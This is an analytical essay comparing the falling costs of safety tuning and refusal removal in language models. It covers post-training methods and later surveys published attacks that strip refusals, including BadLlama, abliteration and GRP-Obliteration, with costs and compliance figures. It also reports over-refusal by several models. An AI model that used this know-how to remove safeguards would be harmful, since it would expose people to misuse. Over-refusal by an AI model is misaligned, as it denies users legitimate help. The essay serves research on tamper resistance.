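# Whether falling costs of post-training favor safety tuning or behavior stripping

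## What do safety tuning and behavior stripping change in a model?

Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. It shapes how the model answers and which requests it refuses. One use is *safety tuning*, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, can use the same methods for *behavior stripping*, which removes the model's refusals or other trained limits. Both use much the same computing power, data and software, so when these get cheaper, both get cheaper, though not necessarily by the same amount. Which one benefits more depends first on how each changes the model.

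### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights over billions or trillions of examples so that it predicts what comes next. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

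Developers mainly use two methods to turn one kind of model into the other. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but on questions paired with good answers. Preference optimization trains a model to favor the better of two or more answers, as judged by people, another model or a rule. It works on whole answers and teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers collect comparisons because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. In the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022, developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model's weights to favor answers that score well.

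*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests refusals with harmless questions and near-identical harmful ones. One pair contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, with killing a person. A base model can already handle the harmless request. In tests for *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 how to kill a Python process, and it never refused in eight runs.

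Safety tuning has to preserve the model's answer to the question about the process and make it refuse the question about the person. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adds training examples that pair the first question with a working command and the second with a refusal. In preference optimization, the model drafts several answers to each question, and the judge picks the command for the first and the refusal for the second. After training on enough such pairs across many subjects, the model also refuses harmful requests that weren't in its training data.

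Developers have since moved beyond a plain yes or no. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older aim as a refusal boundary, with full compliance on one side and outright refusal on the other. The boundary turned out to be brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics, then refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. For GPT-5 the company trained three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to something useful. During reinforcement learning each answer to a safety-related request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

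*r = h × s*

A clearly dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it helps nobody.

### What a refusal leaves in place

A refusal is a behavior. Röttger and colleagues count a response as a full refusal when the model says it cannot answer, meaning that it will not. They count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate. A model's *compliance rate* is the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing. A high rate therefore shows that the model tries to answer such requests, but not that its answers would work.

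Models also refuse questions when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats these knowledge refusals as a separate behavior from safety refusals, one that models usually learn from different data at a different stage. In its experiments, models that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost much of their general ability and accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both.

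A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests apparently still distinguishes them internally from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was fitted on safety-tuned models, then applied unchanged to 138 versions that had been trained further on harmless data. At the end of the request, it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version (an AUROC of at least 0.9987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The signal had faded a few steps later, at the last position before the reply begins, where the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of it.

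*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) similarly found that probes on three code-writing models scored above 0.97 in the later layers after deliberately harmful training. The study fitted a new probe to each model, so this result shows only that the information is still there. The frozen probe provides stronger evidence because it detects the distinction in its original form.

A model's knowledge of the answer to a harmful request is separate from its ability to recognize the request as harmful, and refusal training leaves that knowledge largely intact too. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard to remove afterward. An experiment in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) suggests that the knowledge also helps a model refuse well. The researchers trained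 versions of a single model, varying the share of training questions on hazardous subjects that came with correct answers from 30% to 100%. Versions that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering related harmless ones (a moderate correlation, ρ = 0.54), whereas those that retained less refused the two kinds at more similar rates.

So stripping refusals gives a user access to what the model had already learned, without teaching it anything new. If the model never learned how to do something dangerous, the stripped version will comply but answer badly. The general idea, which Lambert calls the elicitation view, is that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. He expects this view to hold for the light post-training used to specialize a model, but to fail at the frontier, where large-scale reinforcement learning now does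 more than adjust style.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is also a failure of safety tuning, because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the training pairs. The model learns to associate refusal with the wording of harmful requests, and some of that wording also appears in harmless ones. "Kill," for example, appears in both halves of the running example. Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest and partly refused another 21.6%. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

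*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). On one test, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and produced unsafe output for 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and produced unsafe output for 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). These are mostly small models from earlier generations, so their rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a count of refusals is a poor measure of safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also considers excessive caution as real a risk as harmfulness.

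### Safeguards in the weights and around them

The safeguards discussed so far are trained into a model's weights. Providers also use *system-level safeguards*, which are filters, monitoring and account checks outside the model. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, content processing and other software.

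Anthropic has sold the same model with and without classifiers, which are separate programs that detect possible misuse. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two products share one underlying model and that Fable adds the classifiers. According to the company's account in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the earlier Fable 5 sent requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, and more than 95% of sessions never triggered this. Specialists noticed the safeguards more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments, and that another evaluator saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic then adjusted the safeguards for Fable 5.1 to stop fewer harmless requests, but accepted that they would still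 stop some.

A system prompt, the written instructions a provider places before a conversation, also affects a model's behavior without changing its weights. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai than through the programming interface without them.

Who can change these things depends on how the developer releases the model. Users reach an *API-served model* only through its provider's servers, without access to the weights. The provider controls the weights and the filters, and lets others adjust some of the rest. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), businesses that build on Claude can adjust its default behavior within the company's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits the business sets. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. Several studies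 cited by Casper and colleagues show that customers can weaken refusals this way, but the provider still hosts the resulting model and can withdraw it.

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes releasing such a model as a transfer of oversight from the developer to the people downstream. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and a business that hosts the model can run them, but anyone with a private copy can switch them off. The developer also can't recall copies. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released. The only safeguards that every copy of an open-weight model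 necessarily includes are therefore those in the weights, which users can modify.

*Retuning* is any change to a released model's weights by someone other than its developer, whether or not the change is harmful. Some retuners publish the whole altered model, and others publish an *adapter*, a small set of trained parameters added to a large model to change its behavior. *Abliteration* is a weight edit that removes most refusals without ordinary training. *Tamper resistance* is how much retuning a safeguard withstands before it fails. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

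### The two sides, and three meanings of "cheaper"

The defenders include developers who safety-tune models, deployers who put them into products, and small fine-tuners. For example, someone who adapts an open-weight model to a minority language or to legal drafting may want to keep its refusals intact or repair them afterward.

The people who strip behavior from models are a mixed group. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions users of a cybercrime forum and people who make pornography, but also security researchers and police who might simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he objects to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. Many users don't remove safeguards themselves, because they have no reason to or don't know how. They can still end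 up with a stripped model, since any number of people can use a copy that one person has altered.

"Falling cost" can mean that the same change in behavior costs less than it used to. For example, one could compare this year's cost with last year's for getting a given model to refuse a question about killing a person but still answer one about killing a Python process. The same comparison works for the opposite target, a model that answers both.

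Falling post-training costs can also mean that the full program for turning a base model into a competitive product gets cheaper. Lambert describes teams of tens to hundreds of people and budgets in the millions of dollars, with a growing share of computing power going to post-training. A developer's total bill can rise even as each unit of computing gets cheaper, because the developer buys more units.

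Falling costs can also mean that the work takes less expertise. WYSU quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist, and that anyone with an internet connection and a cheap laptop can now do it. That holds for models that fit on a laptop. The largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and skill to run and retune, which is why Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

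These costs can change independently, and a comparison of safety tuning with behavior stripping has to use the same type of cost for both. Comparing the cost of a hobbyist's single edit with that of a developer's entire program would make stripping seem to have the advantage at any price level.

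## Has post-training become cheaper, and for whom?

Making one specific change to a model's behavior takes much less computing power than it did when OpenAI established its post-training recipe in 2022. Most of the savings come from better methods, which keep fewer models in memory, train fewer parameters and store the rest in less space. AI-generated training data has lowered the cost further. Over the same period, the full post-training of a leading model has become far more expensive.

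### Reinforcement learning with four models

OpenAI's recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to turn these choices into a training signal, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer *y* to a question *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that only the difference between two scores affects which answer people choose:

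*P*(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( *r*(x, y₁) − *r*(x, y₂) )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model's weights until its scores predict the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning comes last, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). According to *Efficient RLHF* (2023), PPO needs at least four models at once:

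- The policy is the model in training, and it writes the answers.
- The reward model scores each finished answer.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The developer penalizes the policy for drifting away from it, because the reward model's scores are only accurate for text similar to what it was trained on.
- The value model, or critic, predicts partway through an answer what the final score will be. If the answer does better than predicted, training makes it more likely, and if it does worse, less likely.

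PPO keeps four models in memory, training the policy and value models and freezing the other two. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) count 18 bytes for each trained parameter, including the data needed to update it, and 2 bytes for each frozen one. If each model has 7 billion parameters, that is 126 GB per trained model and 14 GB per frozen one. PPO therefore needs about 280 GB, not counting working memory, which would fill three and a half 80 GB A100 GPUs, a common data-center chip for AI training. PPO also has a dozen or more settings that affect one another, compared with five to seven for supervised fine-tuning.

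The value model also adds to the running time. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compared 300-step runs on eight A100s. The run that trained the value model alongside the policy took 388 GPU-hours, and the run that used a frozen value model took 281. Producing the frozen value model had taken 901 GPU-hours, although the same training also produced the policy that both runs started from.

### Direct preference optimization

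Rafailov and colleagues found a way to learn from the same comparisons without a reward model, a value model or any reinforcement learning. They started from a known result about the goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward while limiting drift from the reference model. The best possible policy for that goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Solving that relation for the reward gives

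*r*(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the question

Here π is the policy's probability of giving the answer, π₀ is the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift. The Bradley-Terry model compares two answers to the same question, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, which uses only the two models' probabilities. With y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

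*L* = −log σ( β log[ π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ] − β log[ π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ] )

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose the question is how to kill a Python process, the preferred answer is a working command, and the rejected answer is a refusal. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the command and halves that of the refusal, the difference between the logarithms becomes 1.39. With β at 1, σ gives 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, σ gives 0.53 and the loss is still 0.63, so training keeps moving the model further from the reference. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output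 degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" reports that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue. DPO needs only the model being trained and a frozen reference model, and it works from a fixed set of pairs, so the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. But the model learns only from the answers in the dataset. Srivastava and Aggarwal therefore favor DPO for style, tone and safety rules, and reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where a model has to discover solutions that nobody has written down. Refusals are among the behaviors that DPO, the cheaper method, handles well.

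### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, kept reinforcement learning but dropped the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. In its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average score replaces the value model's prediction. The advantage *A* of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

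*A*ᵢ = ( *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*) ) / std(*r*)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the policy answers the Python question four times, and two working commands score 1 while two refusals score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each command gets an advantage of +1 and each refusal −1. If all four answers got the same score, the group would teach the model nothing.

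GRPO uses less memory than PPO but requires the model to generate more text. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per question than PPO does, and DeepSeek generated 64 for each question. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting and caught up only after careful tuning, which also takes computing power.

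Srivastava and Aggarwal's estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model compare as follows:

| Method | Models in memory | Minimum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 140 GB |
| GRPO | Policy, reference | 140 GB, plus about 14 GB if a reward model does the scoring |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | 280 GB |

None of these methods defines what a safe answer is. In DPO, the preferred answer is whichever one the dataset labels as preferred, and in PPO and GRPO it is whichever one scores higher. Reversing the labels or scores trains the model toward the opposite behavior, using the same formulas and hardware. Safety tuning and behavior stripping may need different numbers of examples, but the computing cost per example is the same.

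### Training fewer parameters and storing them in less space

DPO and GRPO halve PPO's memory, but both still update every weight in the policy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided that with low-rank adaptation, which is now the usual way to make an adapter. The weights in each layer of a model form large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

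*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The matrix *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. Training changes only these two matrices. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, or 0.39% as many.

*BA* can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few of them, and on GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, one or two were enough. LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and made training about 25% faster. It also cut the size of the saved result from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred customized versions of the model take up about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. A user can merge the adapter into the original weights, and the model then runs as fast as before. Like the algorithms above,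 LoRA can be used whatever the model is being trained to do. Hu and colleagues call it "agnostic to training objective."

With an adapter this small, most of the remaining memory goes to the frozen weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrank those by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so QLoRA divides the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. It converts the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation and keeps the adapter at 16 bits throughout. This cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights still took 5,048 MB, compared with 26 MB for the adapter. The 4-bit versions performed as well as the 16-bit ones, provided that every layer had an adapter.

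Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 144 GB of memory by Srivastava and Aggarwal's rule. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured 30.91 GB with an adapter and 16-bit weights, and 8.26 GB when the weights were also reduced to 4 bits. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls LoRA the standard approach for fine-tuning large models and notes that individuals can now fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer GPU with 24 GB.

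Adapters make reinforcement learning cheaper too. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) loaded one base model into memory and represented PPO's other three models as adapters on top of it.

### Renting the training

People who want to fine-tune a model don't need to own a GPU. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, trains adapters on its own hardware and charges by the token, the word fragment that models read and write. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that a small supervised run on Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 to 15,000 examples repeated a few times, uses 50 million tokens and costs about $20. Huynh puts the same run at about $4.55 on a rented A100 GPU for someone who already has working code. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out GPUs in competition with Tinker, so the low rental estimate deserves some caution.

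Such services also let people train models that no hobbyist could train at home. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that Tinker had added Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. By July 2026, training its successor, Kimi K2.6, cost $4.40 per million tokens, or $220 for a run of 50 million. The price is low for a model of that size because Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Tinker charges only for those.

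This weakens one of the obstacles that Tse and colleagues pointed to, the computing power and skill needed to retune the largest open-weight models. The cost of running the retuned model privately is still an obstacle. Even at 4 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB, which exceeds the combined memory of ten 48-GB GPUs.

Rented training doesn't get steadily cheaper. On July 17, 2026, Tinker raised its training prices by about 10% and its text generation prices by about 50%, citing the rising cost of computing. The increases affected reinforcement learning most because it generates text constantly. The Qwen3-8B run now costs about $22, which is still a small sum for most buyers.

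Adapters can't replace every kind of training. Huynh cites research by Thinking Machines that found LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapters cover all layers and the dataset holds no more information than they can store. Teaching a model a large new body of material exceeds that limit, but changing its tone or how it responds to certain requests usually doesn't.

### The price of a judgment

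For small models, training data often costs more than computing. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,000 math examples in about an hour, on a type of GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is $0.000175 per example (the paper gives $0.00001, an arithmetic slip). Having GPT-4o judge answers cost them $0.0011 per preference example, while an earlier study had paid $0.67 for each human preference through Google Cloud's annotation service. At those prices, 10,000 preferences cost about $6,700 from people and $11 from GPT-4o, compared with $1.75 for the hour of training. DPO needs more computing than this supervised training, but not nearly enough to make the computing cost more than the data.

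Estimates of the price of a human judgment vary widely. Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, gives $0.30 to $0.67 for ordinary annotators and $5 to $50 for experts in a field. Lambert, in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, gives $5 to $20 for human preferences and less than one cent for AI feedback. AI feedback is at least 500 times cheaper by both Lambert's figures and those of Raghavendra and colleagues. Sarr finds it only 11 to 26 times cheaper, but includes the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model as well as the cost of the judgments.

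A price per judgment leaves out much of what human data costs. Lambert describes a smaller data vendor contract as worth about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early data. Vendors favor large customers, so a new team may struggle to get data quickly. Preference data also works best when people compare answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer can't buy one dataset and reuse it indefinitely. Many new teams therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

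AI feedback became practical only when the judging models were good enough, which in Lambert's experience meant models at the level of GPT-4. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that a judging model can pass on or even amplify its own biases. The largest laboratories still buy human data for parts of their work, and how they balance it with AI feedback isn't public.

Developers can also post-train models with fewer examples. Dettmers and colleagues found that a dataset of 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than one of 450,000 examples. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the split between supervised examples and preference examples. On three of their four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them supervised, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them supervised. With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised training alone worked best.

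Data may also cost more than computing at the frontier, where it has to come from specialists. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the 2024 revenue of the main data-labeling companies with the computing cost of that year's leading models and found that labeling cost 3.1 times as much. They also estimate that the 600 training examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would have cost $60,000, while the computing for its training cost $360.

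These figures are rough. The 3.1 ratio counts computing only for the final training runs, not for the experiments before them. The SkyRL-SQL estimate assumes $100 per example. At the $0.0023 that Raghavendra and colleagues paid for each math solution from GPT-4o, 600 examples would cost less than $2, and computing would be the larger expense. Whether data or computing costs more therefore depends largely on whether a model can produce the data or an expert has to.

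### Full programs cost more

While each of these inputs was getting cheaper, developers bought far more of them. Lambert's estimates for Meta's models, which he calls guesses, cover staff, data and computing:

| Model | Released | Estimated post-training cost | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Early 2023 | Well under $1 million | Supervised fine-tuning only |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million human preference pairs, RLHF, safety work |
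| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, larger models, a team of about 200 |

The Llama 2 estimate depends heavily on the price assumed for each preference pair. Its 1.4 million pairs would have cost just under $1 million at $0.67 each, but $7 million to $28 million at Lambert's $5 to $20. The upper end exceeds his estimate for the whole program. The growth in cost from one model to the next is clearer than any single total, because a team of 200 is expensive whatever the price of data.

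More recent evidence concerns computing power rather than dollars. Lambert estimated in early 2025 that post-training could take 40% or more of the computing used to make a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. Epoch AI, a research group, says GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on post-training, though it thinks GPT-5's total was probably larger once experiments are included.

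Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, generalizes from this to all the leading laboratories, but one model is not enough to support that claim. The trend it describes is still consistent with the other evidence.

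Reinforcement learning also uses hardware inefficiently, because much of it consists of generating text. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical capacity, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. A developer that moves spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore gets less computation per dollar of GPU time.

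A team that follows the leaders can spend much less. Tülu 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is an open recipe for post-training that other teams can study and reuse. Lambert, who worked on it, puts its cost at more than $1 million, even though the team bought no human data. The 70-billion-parameter version started from the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the scores that Srivastava and Aggarwal collected, Tülu 3 did slightly better than Meta's version on a test of truthfulness (63.8% to 62.9%). An automated judge also rated Tülu 3's answers above a common standard more often than it did Meta's (49.8% to 34.4%).

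The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because Meta's covers a whole family of models and a commercial product. The Tülu team could also draw on methods that others had paid to develop. Lambert describes learning from stronger models' outputs as a fundamental part of successful post-training, and only later teams can do this. He still didn't expect open recipes to match the best closed models.

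### Who pays less

Changing a model's behavior has become cheaper for everyone who has its weights. An 8-billion-parameter model once needed a small cluster for full fine-tuning, but can now be trained on a consumer GPU or through Tinker for about $20. AI feedback can also replace most of the human judgments. These savings benefit a company adapting a model to legal drafting, an academic testing a safeguard, a small team repairing refusals that customization has weakened, and a hobbyist removing refusals.

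A full post-training program now costs frontier companies more than it used to. They pay less for each judgment and training example, but competition keeps adding to what a new model has to do. Safety tuning is part of that program, and much of it has to be redone for each model because preference data goes out of date. Teams that only want to match an earlier generation of models now pay less, as Tülu 3 shows, but a million dollars is still too much for most individuals and small companies.

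The need for expertise has fallen most for simple changes to small models. DPO has far fewer settings to get wrong than PPO, and a service such as Tinker handles the hardware. Tinker's customers still have to write the training code, choose the data and check the result, and those tasks get harder as the desired behavior gets more complicated. Even if GPUs cost less, a developer that wants a model to refuse dangerous requests in many languages without refusing harmless ones still has to specify and test that behavior.

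## What does it cost to remove trained refusals?

In 2023, researchers removed the refusals from the most capable open-weight model of the time for less than $200. A year later, doing the same to a newer model of the same size cost less than $2.50 in computing. In 2026, Anthropic spent about $4,400 to remove refusals from a much larger model. Removal has become cheaper for models of a given size, but the strongest open models have grown, and the published figures don't all cover the same work.

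### The BadLlama experiments

BadLlama is a series of experiments on Meta's Llama models by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and its collaborators. The first, in 2023, removed the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. A companion study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), included the 70-billion-parameter version. It used a single GPU to train an adapter, and the GPU and training data together cost less than $200.

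The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful test requests (5% compliance), and the altered one refused 5 (99.4% compliance). Software counted the refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a person read every answer from the altered model to catch refusals the software missed.

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports the cost of removing refusals from Llama 3. Training an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter version took 5 minutes on one A100 GPU and cost less than $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. A free cloud service could also handle the smaller model in 30 minutes. The adapter is less than 100 MB, and anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model, so only the first person has to pay for the training.

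Volkov puts the GPU time for removing refusals at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The fall in dollars from 2023 to 2024 is harder to interpret because the $200 budget included the cost of making the training data, whereas Volkov reused data from the earlier experiments and priced only the GPU time. Some of the apparent saving therefore comes from leaving out the cost of the data. None of these figures includes the researchers' wages.

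### Did the price keep falling?

Volkov forecast that a further two- to tenfold cut should be possible in 2025. Leaner methods in the same paper had already achieved part of it. They reduced the time fivefold for the 8-billion-parameter model, to one minute, but only 1.5-fold for the 70-billion-parameter model, to 30 minutes.

No one seems to have properly checked the forecast by repeating the experiment on the same models and counting refusals in the same way. The closest evidence is in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), for which Young abliterated ten models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters with a publicly available tool. The 73 runs took 32.7 GPU-hours, or about 27 minutes each. An A100 rents for about $2 an hour in 2026, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). At that price an average run would cost about 90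 cents, and a newer GPU would cost somewhat more.

These runs were no faster than Volkov's. Both of the main 2024 experiments took about 0.6 minutes per billion parameters. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest size Young used, would take about 20 minutes. But Young's tool tried many candidate edits in each run and picked one, while Volkov's times appear to cover a single training run with the settings already chosen, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. For small models, whether the forecast is right hardly matters anymore, because even a tenfold cut in the price of a $2.50 job saves only $2.25.

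Cheaper reinforcement learning methods can also remove refusals. Microsoft's GRP-Obliteration, from 2026, does this with an adapted version of GRPO, which needs no value model.

Better safety training could in principle make refusals harder to remove. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, using 972 harmful requests and the same search effort for each model. With one family of edits, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more of its refusals than the older one. With another approach, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one of these differences, an increase for the OLMo models, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

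A fixed budget removes fewer refusals from some newer models and more from others. Young's results also apply only at that budget. Someone who spends ten dollars instead of one can try more edits, and the study didn't measure how many refusals would remain.

### GLM-5.3

The most expensive published removal involved GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) tested how easily an attacker could get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic also abliterated the model. The cost figures here come from Vonk's (2026) summary of the study in *Open weights, no brakes*.

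Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400. The model's refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team that had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. By that estimate, inexperience accounted for nearly three quarters of the cost. Other people had already put modified versions of the model online within days of its release, and anyone can download one without paying for the training.

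| Published | Model | GPU time | Cost | Compliance rate | Ability afterward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Tens of hours | Under $200 | Most refusals gone | Largely kept | BadLlama; GPU time from Volkov |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | One GPU, hours not given | Under $200, including data | 5% to 99.4% | No loss on two tests | Lermen and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 | Similar to the best known attacks | Minimal loss | Volkov |
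| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 | Similar to the best known attacks | Minimal loss | Volkov |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 2,200 hours (600 with experience) | $4,400 ($1,200) | Under 10% to 88–98% | No loss on science questions | Vonk, on Anthropic's study |
| November 2026 | Ten models, 4B to 32B | About 27 minutes per run | About $1 per run | Varied widely | Loss not reliably limited | Young |

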